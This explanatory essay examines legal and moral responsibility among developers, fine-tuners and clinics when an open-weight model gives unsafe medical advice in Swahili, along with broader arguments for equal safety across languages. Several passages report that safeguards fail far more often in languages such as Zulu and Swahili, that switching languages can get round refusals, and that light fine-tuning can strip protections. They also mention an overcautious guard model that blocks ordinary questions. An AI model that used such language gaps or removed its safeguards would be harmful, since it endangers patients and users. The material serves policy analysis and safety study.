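The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December, which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

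Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Developers released Gemma 3, gpt-oss and the other models in the language studies before the change, so claims against those developers would probably fall under the old rules, even if a clinic downloaded a copy in 2027. The clinic's own service could count as a new product and fall under the new rules.

Each member state has to turn the directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five, including Malta, with no known progress. The German parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December,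 according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Without a national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

### Three American cases about language

In August 1959 two farm workers from Puerto Rico spent a day dusting with parathion, a poisonous insecticide, on a farm in Massachusetts. Both died that evening. One could read some English and the other could read none. The manufacturer's label had a long warning in English about gloves, masks and washing. The US Department of Agriculture had approved the warning with one change of wording. The farmer testified that he had supplied masks and told the workers they were likely to die without them.

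In *Hubbard-Hall Chemical Company v. Charles L. Silverman* (1965), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict that an insecticide manufacturer had been negligent. Judge Wyzanski, writing for the court, reasoned that the company should have foreseen that labourers with limited education and reading ability would use the product. The jury could therefore find the label inadequate because it had no skull and crossbones or similar symbol. Federal approval allowed the company to ship the insecticide across state lines, but did not prove that it had taken reasonable care. The court did not require a warning in Spanish.

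The second case began with a factory fire in Miami in 1988. The factory's owner blamed rags soaked in boiled linseed oil, which can ignite without a flame. Two brothers from Nicaragua had used the oil that day for the first time. One could not read English, and the other had difficulty understanding the label. The label had no symbols, and its fire warning was on the back in English. The manufacturer and the retailer, Home Depot, had agreed to advertise together, and Home Depot regularly advertised in Miami's Spanish-language media.

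The companies argued that no warning would have helped because the brothers had not read the label. Judge Moreno (1992), in *Stanley Industries, Inc. v. WM Barr & Co., Inc*, replied that the label's alleged fault, its lack of Spanish or symbols, had kept them from reading it. Given the advertising and the number of Miami workers who did not speak English, the judge left it to a jury to decide whether the warning was adequate. The jury later found for Home Depot, according to In Compliance Magazine, but three days before the verdict the retailer had reportedly asked many of its suppliers to add Spanish to their labels.

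Florida law has not developed in the factory owner's favour. A woman who sued over a propane heater compared its marketing in Miami to that in the linseed oil case, but she lost, and a federal appeals court affirmed the ruling in a 2012 opinion by Judge Barkett. Carlton Fields' *Does Florida Recognize a Duty to Warn in Spanish* notes that no Florida state court had imposed such a duty. The firm represented the defence in the heater case, so it had an interest in the question.

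The California case concerned children's aspirin. In March 1986 a mother who could read only Spanish gave three tablets to her baby, who was less than four months old and had cold symptoms. The baby developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that studies had linked to aspirin, and suffered severe brain damage. The packaging carried a warning about the syndrome in English only. The company knew that many of its customers were Hispanic and had advertised the aspirin in Spanish in Los Angeles and New York, but the mother had not seen or heard these ads.

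In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (Kennard, 1993), the California Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that makers of nonprescription drugs had no duty in tort law (the law of civil wrongs) to print warnings in languages other than English. Complying with a regulation does not usually protect a company from liability, but here federal and state law controlled drug labels in detail and required only English. The parties agreed that more than 148 languages were spoken in the United States. If juries decided each case separately, manufacturers would in practice have to add warnings in many of those languages, and the package might become so crowded that people could not find the warning in their own.

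Kennard thought legislators were better placed to decide which languages to include. California already required some public information in any language spoken by a set share of the people affected, from 1% to 10% depending on the law. The federal drug regulator had once required companies to supply Spanish versions of certain prescription leaflets on request, but found that the companies had trouble getting accurate translations. The court left open whether a company would be liable if its foreign-language advertising misled people about a product's risks. In a separate opinion, Justice Mosk argued that praising a drug in a foreign language would be misleading unless the company also took reasonable steps to warn readers of that language before they used the drug.

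### Where the comparison with labels fails

In the California case, every family got the same aspirin, but the mother could not read the English warning. A model that withholds a dangerous dose in English but gives it in Swahili behaves differently by language, so the patient's complaint is closer to a design defect than to a missing translation. The court in *Ramirez* did not decide that question, and it expressly limited its ruling on warnings to nonprescription drugs.

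Some of Kennard's reasoning still applies. Safety training in 50 languages requires accurate translations and people who can check them, though it doesn't crowd a package. A judge who had to choose which of the world's 7,000 languages a model must handle safely would have the same reasons to leave the choice to legislators. But Kennard could adopt detailed rules that specified English. The EU AI Act contains no rule that testing in English is enough, so a court has no equivalent standard to adopt.

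The cases about labels fit model cards better. A model card in English may be useless to a Swahili-speaking patient, but the clinic's staff could probably read it. Moreno distinguished people who could not read a label from people who simply had not, and a clinic that ignored a clear warning would be in the weaker position. But Mosk's argument could apply to a developer that advertises a model in 140 languages after testing its safety only in English. The difficulty is that the patient probably never saw the advertising the clinic relied on.

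The label in *Hubbard-Hall* lacked a skull and crossbones, which would have warned both workers without translation. For a clinic, the nearest equivalent might be to pass every question about doses to a nurse, whatever language the question is in.

### Recent bills and rulings on AI

Legislators have begun to propose rules for dividing liability between developers and deployers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. As introduced, the bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

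In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made negligence easier to prove. Claims in the EU depend on the product liability directive and national law.

American judges are already applying older law to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over a chatbot could proceed against the company that ran it, and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The judge did not decide whether either company was liable, but a developer cannot assume it is safe from such claims just because another company built the final product.

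### The clinic under each legal system

Suppose first that the clinics are in an EU country that has adopted the new rules, and that everyone released their software after 8 December 2026. The clinic network built the service, so it is probably the manufacturer and would owe the patient compensation if the service was defective. Public funding would not exempt the network, because the directive covers products made for publicly funded services. The charity gave its version away and probably falls outside the directive if that version counts as free and open-source software. The developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component if it released the model commercially with the weakness already in it.

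If the patient and the clinics were in Massachusetts, the patient could argue that the developer should have foreseen Swahili-speaking users, but the clinics would be more obvious defendants because they knew their patients' language. In Florida, evidence that the developer had promoted the model for use in Swahili would strengthen the claim. In California, the developer would cite *Ramirez*, and the patient would answer that the problem was the model's behaviour, not the language of its warnings.

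The table separates what courts and legislators have decided from what follows only by inference.

| Legal system | Decided | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Software is a product, and a licence cannot limit the patient's claim | Weights are a component, and a company's free release can be commercial |
| Massachusetts | A jury may find an approved label inadequate for foreseeable users who cannot read it | A developer should foresee patients who write in Swahili |
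| Florida | There is no automatic duty to warn in two languages, according to federal courts | Promoting a model in a language could help a claim reach a jury |
| California | Makers of nonprescription drugs have no tort duty to warn in other languages | The ruling does not protect a model that behaves more dangerously in another language |

Under any of these systems, the patient would probably sue the clinics first, because they are nearby and hold the message log, while the developer may be abroad. If the clinics paid and then tried to recover money from the developer, the licence could matter. The EU directive stops a contract from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but it does not give the same protection to a company that accepted the software "as is".

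## Developer, fine-tuner or deployer: the grounds for responsibility

When a model gives a patient a dangerous answer in Swahili, being responsible can mean having caused the answer, deserving blame for it, having had the job of preventing it, or owing the patient compensation. A different organisation could be responsible in each sense. For example, a court can order a developer to compensate the patient without finding that the developer did anything wrong.

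### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. As the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells it, the captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he was sane enough to deserve blame.

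In the story one man is responsible in every sense, but in the clinic example each sense can apply to a different party. Suppose the developer did almost no safety training in Swahili, and the original model recommends dangerous doses in that language. The developer's omission is then a cause of the patient's injury. Suppose also that the charity discovered the problem while fine-tuning the model but didn't mention it on the download page, so that more clinics would adopt its version. The charity deserves most of the blame because it hid a danger it knew about. It was the clinic network's job to protect its patients, whoever supplied the software. And a public insurance scheme for medical injuries may owe the patient compensation, though it had nothing to do with the model.

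An insurer can pay the patient's bills, but a remedy can also include retraining the model to protect future patients, which an insurer can't do.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to blame. In a more basic sense, responsibility is the ability to explain one's conduct. A developer that released a model without adequately testing it in Swahili might justify this by showing that it could afford to test only 20 languages and chose those with the most users. Or it might offer an excuse, such as a translation agency's assurance that a faulty Swahili test was sound. Either answer could clear the developer of blame, but people can still reasonably expect it to give one.

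### The problem of many hands

When several organisations contribute to a harm, each can point to the others. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty among government officials the problem of many hands. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everybody together. Blaming everybody equally, for instance, ignores who did more.

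In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. These conditions concern individuals inside organisations, but they also help to assess the claims of the companies that develop, fine-tune and deploy a model.

The usual test of cause is whether the harm would have happened anyway, and in the clinic example this test can excuse both the developer and the charity. Suppose the developer never taught the model to refuse dose questions in Swahili, and the charity's training would have erased any such refusals. The developer can then correctly say that the charity would have removed the safeguard anyway, and the charity can correctly say that there was no safeguard to remove.

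Thompson therefore uses a wider test. An act also counts as a cause if the harm would have depended on it in the absence of any other act that was enough to produce the harm. Without the charity's training, the patient's injury would have depended on the developer's omission, and without that omission, it would have depended on the charity's training, so both are causes.

A developer might also argue that if it had not released the model, the clinics would have used another company's equally unsafe one. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one company, it works for all of them, so nobody would be responsible. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) reports a similar-sounding policy argument from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep capable models from malicious people, who could get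 them elsewhere. That may be a good argument against a ban, because it concerns what a ban would achieve, but it does not excuse a developer from testing a model it has chosen to release.

Ignorance is a better excuse, but only if the person was neither negligent nor deliberately ignorant. Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive who did not know that a particular drilling team would skip a procedure. The executive is still responsible if such mistakes were likely, as they are when a company rewards speed. Similarly, a developer that had never heard of the clinics is still responsible if it should have known that models' refusals are often weaker in languages other than English.

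People who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. The clinics may have found no other affordable model that could write Swahili, but they could still have limited the service to appointments and opening hours. Thompson advises asking which alternatives were realistically available and describing the failure precisely. It is much easier to say who could have tested the model on 20 Swahili questions about medicines before patients used it than to say who was responsible for "unsafe AI in Swahili".

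### What each organisation can see

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, re-examines all four for machine learning. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the problem to services that several companies run together.

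A company's "accountability horizon" is the limit of what it can see along a supply chain. It knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps their suppliers and customers, but little beyond that. The company that trains a model doesn't know all the ways people will use it, and the company that uses the model doesn't know how it was trained. Often, nobody knows enough about both the training and the use to assess the risks.

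Cobbe and colleagues were writing about models that companies host and rent out, and open weights change what each side can see. The clinics can test their copy as often as they like, and nobody can alter it without their knowledge. The developer sees even less than a hosting company would. The clinics still know little about the training data, so open weights help them find a failure more than explain it.

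*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the organisation at the end of the chain. Companies may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may appear only when one company's work is combined with another's, as when fine-tuning on harmless Swahili leaflets weakens a model's refusals.

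Such chains create what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of research on accountability failures, sorts their causes, including supply chains that cross organisations, into nine categories.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. One engineer had built a machine translation demonstration from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had made it. He also did not think it was his job to correct biased translations, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

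Another engineer compared his work to making the machine that makes pipes, which someone else then turns into gun barrels. An open-source contributor said they "can't control what people do". Widder and Nafus did not see these answers as excuses, because engineers learn to divide software into separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole, and their employers divide responsibility the same way. The study had only 27 participants, some of them the researchers' existing contacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. But the translation engineer's reasoning would make the clinics responsible for a Swahili safety gap, even though every engineer earlier in the chain knew that such gaps exist.

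The study suggests that each organisation could add what it has learned to a model card that is passed on with the model, and that customers could ask suppliers harder questions. Alternatively, engineers could stop using general-purpose components and build software with the people it is for. In one such project, the team met community health workers in North Carolina every week for 19 months to create a patient intake form. Few charities could work at that pace, but a team that did would probably have heard about leftover medicines.

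### Five grounds for assigning responsibility

Control and knowledge are grounds for responsibility under Thompson's conditions, since a person who lacks both has a good excuse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly proposes that organisations share responsibility according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

Benefit is a ground for responsibility in the theory of enterprise liability. Under this theory, a business that profits from an activity that will injure some people, however careful the business is, should pay for those injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Otherwise, the few people injured would bear the losses from a service that many enjoy. An open-weight developer can object that it gave the model away, although a free model may still bring it cloud customers, skilled recruits and influence.

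Capacity means money, staff and equipment. Thompson notes that people often hold whole organisations responsible because organisations have the greatest capacity to compensate victims and carry out reforms. But capacity alone cannot create a duty. A rich oil company could afford to make the model safe in Swahili, but nobody would think it had to. Capacity is a better guide to how much to expect of an organisation that is already involved.

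The idea of assigning responsibility by lowest cost comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he wanted to replace many disputes about fault with the simpler rule that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply would pay for it. The aim was to minimise the total cost of injuries and their prevention, of spreading losses, and of running the legal system.

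In the clinic example, the cheapest solution depends on how many organisations use the model in Swahili. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer could make the model safe in Swahili for $200,000, while each deployer could get the same protection for its own service for $2,000. Ten deployers could do the work themselves for $20,000 in total, but with more than 100, it would be cheaper for the developer to do it. If every deployer still had to spend $500 checking the developer's work, this would be cheaper only with at least 134 deployers. Before release, a developer cannot know how many deployers will use the model in Swahili, and download counts don't show which languages people use.

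Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa point out in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that if neither side knows the other's costs, neither can tell which of them a court would hold liable, and both may do too little. Suppose an injury would cost $100,000, the developer could prevent it for $60,000, and the clinics could prevent it for $70,000. Each thinks there is an even chance that a court will hold it liable for being the one that could have prevented the injury for less. Each therefore expects to pay $50,000 on average if it does nothing, which is less than the cost of prevention, so neither acts and the patient is injured. A rule that assigns each side's duties in advance would avoid this.

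The table applies the five grounds to the original example, in which the developer had never heard of the clinics and the charity had tested only for accuracy.

| Ground | Question | Strongest candidate in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who could have changed the outcome? | Developer before release, clinics afterwards |
| Knowledge | Who knew of the danger, or should have? | Developer for language gaps in general, clinics for what patients ask |
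| Benefit | Who gains from the activity that creates the risk? | Developer, if the free model brings it business |
| Capacity | Who has the money, staff and equipment? | Developer |
| Lowest cost | Who could prevent the harm most cheaply? | Developer if many services use Swahili, clinics if few do |

### The case for the developer

The first argument for holding the developer responsible is that it caused the safety gap between English and Swahili. The developer can reply that it did not decide how much Swahili is on the web, and that a fine-tuner may have caused the gap. But in tests by Aziz and colleagues, refusal rates in Swahili varied so widely between models that developers' own choices probably matter a good deal too.

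The developer can also make a repair once for everyone who later downloads the new version and leaves its weights unchanged. The repair is less reliable in fine-tuned versions. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have undone protections against harmful fine-tuning with fewer than 100 training examples. A charity that trains a model on health leaflets may undo a repair by accident, so the developer's work helps most when deployers use the developer's version unchanged.

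Finally, the developer invited people everywhere to use the model. Developers answer that inviting people to use a model doesn't amount to promising that it is safe. OpenAI and Meta both use their model cards to leave some of the safety work to the organisations that build on their models. These statements give fair warning, but they don't settle who is responsible. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards can pass on information but cannot allocate responsibility. Permissive licences are little better at allocating it, because they grant such broad rights that they leave little legal room for limits on use.

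Developers' best defence is that they cannot foresee or monitor every use. Casper and colleagues add that the lack of central monitoring makes it harder to study an open model's risks or to see where to intervene. This defence is strong against blame for events after release, such as the charity's choice of leaflets, but weak against blame for the model's condition at release, because a developer can test refusals in Swahili without knowing who will use the model.

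The developer also gave up its control voluntarily. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because nobody can reverse a release, what the developer does beforehand matters more. *Beyond the Binary* similarly argues that developers should assess the risks before release and not rely on enforcing their licences, since people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

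A developer can also limit misuse without fully controlling how a model is used. One engineer in the interviews had removed some tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition. Others could still build the missing parts, but they would have to do the work themselves. Similarly, better refusals in Swahili would protect patients at every clinic that had no wish to remove those refusals.

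### The case for the fine-tuner

The charity chose to add Swahili, and if a developer has never claimed that its model works in a language, it seems fair to expect the organisation that adds the language to make sure the model is safe in it. But the charity may have added Swahili only because the developer had neglected it. If the charity were responsible for every weakness it inherited, its safest option would be to leave its patients without a model in their language.

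The charity also knows Swahili and could easily tell a natural question from a bad translation. But it does not know which requests the developer trained the model to refuse, or why. Someone fluent in Swahili may never have tested a model for safety, and may think to check only its accuracy.

The charity controls the weights but may lack the means to use that control well. Its bargaining position is also weak. Cobbe and colleagues observe that customers usually depend on a large AI provider far more than the provider depends on any one of them. An open-weight model reduces this dependence because the charity keeps its copy whatever the developer does, but it gives the charity no way to obtain the developer's safety data.

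Cobbe and colleagues made a related criticism of the EU AI Act while it was still a proposal. They warned that it could make companies far down the supply chain responsible for training they had not done, while leaving the company that did the training with no responsibility for it. The downstream companies could never comply, so they might pretend to. A charity that had to certify the safety of an entire model would face the same temptation.

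A narrower duty to test for changes caused by fine-tuning avoids most of these objections. The charity can send the same Swahili requests to the model before and after fine-tuning it, then publish both sets of results. It doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, and the clinics would learn whether the charity had made the model less safe. If the charity skipped such an easy comparison, its ignorance would be hard to excuse.

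### The case for the deployer

The clinics know their users better than anyone else in the chain does. They know that patients write in Swahili and ask about medicines. Other deployers may not know in advance which languages people will use, although they can check their logs after the first week.

Deployers can also act on what they know, because they can test the model, add a guard model or decline to launch. Tests and guard models can miss failures in Swahili. Declining to launch protects patients from bad advice but deprives them of good advice, and some may have no nurse to ask. The clinics' best option may be a limited service that leaves questions about doses to staff.

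The other argument for holding deployers responsible is that they have the last chance to prevent the harm. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". Ghosh was talking about AI agents and the permissions people give them, but his point also applies to the clinics' filters and nurses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open models, assigns product liability to deployers of modified models. It also calls for safety evaluations before release and new tests after modification, so even a defence of open weights can leave developers with safety work.

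A deployer should not bear all the responsibility just because it comes last in the chain. Every clinic using the model would have to look for the same weakness in the same weights, and the least careful would miss it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson distinguishes responsibility (having contributed to an outcome) from accountability (having to answer for it or face penalties). Penalties are less likely to change anyone's behaviour if they fall on people who do not believe they contributed. Fining the clinics would encourage them to check their service but give the developer no reason to improve its next model.

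The clinics do have to answer for using this model with these patients, because they alone made that decision and they could have checked the model first.

### When the facts change

Suppose there is no charity, and the clinics install the developer's original weights. Nobody else has trained the model, so the weakness must have been there at release. The developer is responsible for the weakness because it controlled the training, and the clinics are responsible for using the model unchecked because they controlled the launch. If the developer had stated plainly in the model card that the model often gives dangerous medical answers in Swahili, most of the blame would shift to the clinics, because they would have known of the danger and gone ahead.

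A student who trains a small model in her spare time and posts it online for free controls the training as fully as any company would, but she earns nothing from the model and cannot pay for tests in dozens of languages. Her responsibility is therefore limited by what she is able to do. It would be unreasonable to expect her to repair the model's Swahili, but she can write in the model card that she tested it only in English. A company that sells a medical service using her model has both the income and the means to test it, and should do so.

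In another variation, the developer supplied a guard model that worked in Swahili, but the clinics' manager switched it off after patients complained that it blocked ordinary questions. The clinics are responsible in this case because they controlled whether the guard was used. The complaints may have been justified, since a guard that blocks half of patients' questions is of little use, but the manager could have dealt with them in other ways, such as sending blocked questions to a nurse. The developer would share responsibility if it had known how often the guard blocked harmless questions in Swahili and had not told anyone.

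Finally, suppose the clinics advertise their service only in English, and a patient who began in English switches to Swahili because she is tired and worried. Her switch is one cause of the dangerous answer, since the English answer would have been safe. But she is not to blame, because she had no reason to think the same question would get a more dangerous answer in her own language. Both the clinics and the developer could have expected some patients to switch. Someone who switches languages to get a harmful answer is to blame for the attempt, because they know what the safeguard is for and intend to avoid it, but the developer and the deployer still have to explain why it worked.

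## Language equity: arguments for and against equal safety

The tired patient got a more dangerous answer because she switched from English to Swahili. Many people would call that unfair, whoever was to blame. Language equity is the principle that a technology's benefits and protections should not depend on the language a person speaks. It combines several demands, and a developer can meet one while failing another.

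### Equal usefulness, equal protection and an equal say

Equal usefulness means that a model answers harmless questions as well in Swahili as in English. Equal protection means that its safeguards prevent harm as reliably in both. An equal say means that Swahili speakers have as much influence as English speakers over what the model treats as harmful.

Microsoft researchers made a small model much more useful in Chichewa but did not test whether it refused harmful requests in that language. A model that refused every message in Khmer would protect Khmer speakers but be useless to them. Another model might score equally well in Thai and English on translated tests, yet apply American ideas of harm in both. A community's input may also have no effect. Researchers have written almost 3,000 safety tests in Albanian, but no developer has to use them.

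Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that AI models are both less safe and less useful for speakers of low-resource languages. Their position paper, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cites a 2024 study of GPT-4 in 19 languages. The share of harmful replies rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages. The model followed instructions almost perfectly in English but only about 80% of the time in low-resource languages. In Javanese, it produced text resembling the rhetoric of Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, but refused to answer a student's question about the history of those killings.

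These figures describe an old model. Lucas and colleagues open their paper by attributing the Javanese failures to GPT-5, which did not exist when the study they cite came out. They acknowledge that their main numbers come largely from this one study and need replication. Their own review supports the more modest claim that safety research neglects low-resource languages. Only 18 of the 207 safety studies they examined meaningfully evaluated these languages.

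### The fairness argument

One argument for equal safety starts from what a developer owes the people who use its model:

1. A developer's safety training and testing protect people from harm.
2. When a developer releases a model for anyone to use, its choices help to decide how much of this protection each language gets.
3. Nobody should get less protection because of a characteristic they did not choose and cannot easily change, unless there is a good enough reason.
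4. A person's first language is such a characteristic.
5. A developer therefore needs a good enough reason to protect speakers of one language less than speakers of another.

Llama 2 offers some evidence for the second premise. Lucas and colleagues report that after safety training, its rate of harmful replies fell from 77.4% to 35.6% in high-resource languages and from 80.4% to 57.0% in low-resource languages. The rates were similar before training, but in percentage points they fell nearly twice as much in high-resource languages.

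A developer could reply that it had left nobody worse off. The same would be true of a city that installed smoke alarms in only half its districts, but residents of the other half could still ask why. Cost is often a good reason. A developer with a limited budget can justify working on Swahili before Icelandic, because far more people speak Swahili. Testing a model's general knowledge in 14 languages but publishing no safety results for any of them would be harder to justify.

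The argument should not be read as a demand for equality by any means, since a developer could achieve equality by making English less safe. Lucas and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested 20 guard models on 50 dialects of English. The guards classified 82.8% of messages correctly in Standard American English and 67.1% on average in the dialects. Adding eight examples to the guards' instructions reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but accuracy in Standard American English fell to 67.7% and protection in the dialects did not improve. Training the guards on the dialects almost eliminated the overall gap and raised accuracy to 97.4%.

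Fairness cannot require identical test results, because some language will rank last even if the system treats them all alike. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. Chance alone produced an average gap between the best and worst results of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language, and 4.6 points with 400.

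Fairness requires a developer to consider every kind of harm its safeguards prevent in English, including harm to a single person, such as a patient given the wrong dose. Fairness also applies to usefulness, so a developer could not meet its obligation to Khmer speakers by making the model refuse everything they wrote.

### The common-security argument

Another argument appeals to the interests of people who will never use a low-resource language:

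1. Some kinds of help, such as instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, endanger people everywhere, whatever language the instructions are in.
2. Anyone with translation software can use a model in a language they do not speak.
3. A model's protection against these harms is therefore only as strong as its safeguards in the weakest language in which it can give useful help.
4. Developers should protect everyone from such harms, including English speakers.
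5. Developers should therefore repair serious weaknesses in every language in which a model could give such help.

In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) argue for multilingual safety on grounds of fairness, but also because missing safeguards "undermine safety for all users". On this argument, a government has a reason to care about safety in Zulu even if none of its citizens speak it. They also criticize major international safety initiatives for not mentioning languages explicitly or prominently. They work at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that develops multilingual models, and wrote the paper partly for policymakers.

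Fairness and security also lead to different priorities. In Yong and colleagues' 2023 test of GPT-4, safeguards failed for about 53% of unsafe requests in Zulu and 43% in Scottish Gaelic. A developer concerned with fairness would probably fix Zulu first, because Scottish Gaelic has fewer than 100,000 speakers and nearly all of them also speak English. For security, the two are almost equally urgent, because an attacker can use either language.

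The common-security argument covers only severe harms that can spread. It does not cover a model recommending a dangerous dose in Swahili, because that endangers only the patient. A developer could also satisfy the argument by making a model refuse all requests in small languages, which would remove the weakness but leave speakers of those languages unable to use the model in their own language.

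The argument from misuse is also weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones. Someone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away, and then doesn't need to use a language in which they are weak. Strengthening the safeguards in those languages would still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to retrain the model, and people who use it through a deployer's service and cannot alter the weights. The fairness argument is unaffected, because a patient asking about tablets is not trying to get around the safeguards.

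### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook in Myanmar is the best-known case of a technology company serving a language it could not safely oversee. In 2014, Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. A second started in early 2015. Reviewers in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, but none spoke Burmese. Facebook's automated systems had trouble too, partly because of how computers displayed Burmese fonts. Reuters put the number of users in the country at 18 million by 2018, about a third of the population.

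In 2017 Myanmar's military attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A United Nations fact-finding mission later found enough information to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission itself had reported a post that targeted a human rights defender, under which commenters called for the person's death. According to the mission's account, quoted in The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018), it reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules.

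How much violence Facebook caused is less certain. In March 2018, the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke of social media's "determining role", according to Time. The final report was more cautious, calling for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real-world violence. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech for the country.

Facebook commissioned BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), but BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, kept editorial control. BSR consulted about 60 people affected by or involved in the problem, which local groups had been raising concerns about since 2012. Most thought Facebook's written rules were largely suitable but poorly enforced, and that enforcing them required Burmese staff who understood the country. Some local organisations resented doing the work for the company. "At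 times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us", one person said, adding that they lacked the resources. A regional team that tests a large developer's model for free could make the same complaint.

Facebook (2018) accepted that it had not done enough in Myanmar. By the time of the assessment, it had more than 60 staff working on the country and planned to have 100 by the end of the year. Even with about 99 reviewers, it had only one for every 202,000 users in Myanmar, compared with a global average of one for every 115,000, according to figures in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*.

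Facebook was nearly as useful in Burmese as in other languages, since millions of people relied on it, but it failed to protect people and gave locals little say. An open-weight model can end up in the same position if it writes fluent Burmese but its developer has tested its safety only in English.

The comparison is imperfect because Facebook kept control of its service. It could hire reviewers, delete posts and, in August 2018, ban 20 military-linked individuals and organisations. A developer has none of these powers over a copy of its weights running in Myanmar, so before releasing the weights it has to do much of the work that Facebook did years late.

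Facebook also chose which posts to promote. Opinio Juris' "The Role of Social Media is Significant" (2018) argues that removing accounts is not enough when a platform's own algorithms spread hateful content. A language model does not distribute what it writes, so a person who uses one to produce propaganda still needs a platform or printer, which weakens the developer's link to the harm. However, a model composes its own replies, whereas Facebook's users wrote the posts, so the developer cannot say that it merely carried someone else's words.

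BSR warned against exaggerating Facebook's role, because the state has the primary duty to protect human rights. But in Myanmar the state was among those responsible. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, uses material from 43 Facebook pages to examine the military's role in spreading hatred. A company cannot rely on local authorities to correct its failures when those authorities are exploiting them.

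Continuing control does not guarantee good protection either. *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) tracked 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026. Within a month, 57% disappeared, though some users may have deleted their own. Human Rights Myanmar reported the remaining 100, and Facebook removed three. After appeals, 36% of the original posts were still online. Over half the posts targeted the Rohingya, nearly a decade after the attacks on them, though the sample does not represent all hate speech in Myanmar.

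### Dropping small languages

If developers had to make their models equally safe in every language they supported, they might support fewer languages. Khmer speakers, for example, could then lose a flawed but useful model without getting a safer one, which would be a serious loss for a patient with no nurse to ask.

Developers sometimes narrow their coverage. Cohere's research lab released Aya 101, an open model for 101 languages, and followed it with Aya Expanse, which covers 23. Peppin and colleagues mention the "curse of multilinguality", the tendency of a model to get worse at individual languages as it covers more of them. This is a more likely reason for the change than a safety duty, which they do not connect to it. Developers also limit what they promise without removing anything from a model, as Meta did with its short list of supported languages for Llama 4. There seems to be no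 documented case of a developer withdrawing a language because a law required the model to be safe in it. The objection is therefore a reasonable prediction about incentives, but there is little direct evidence for it.

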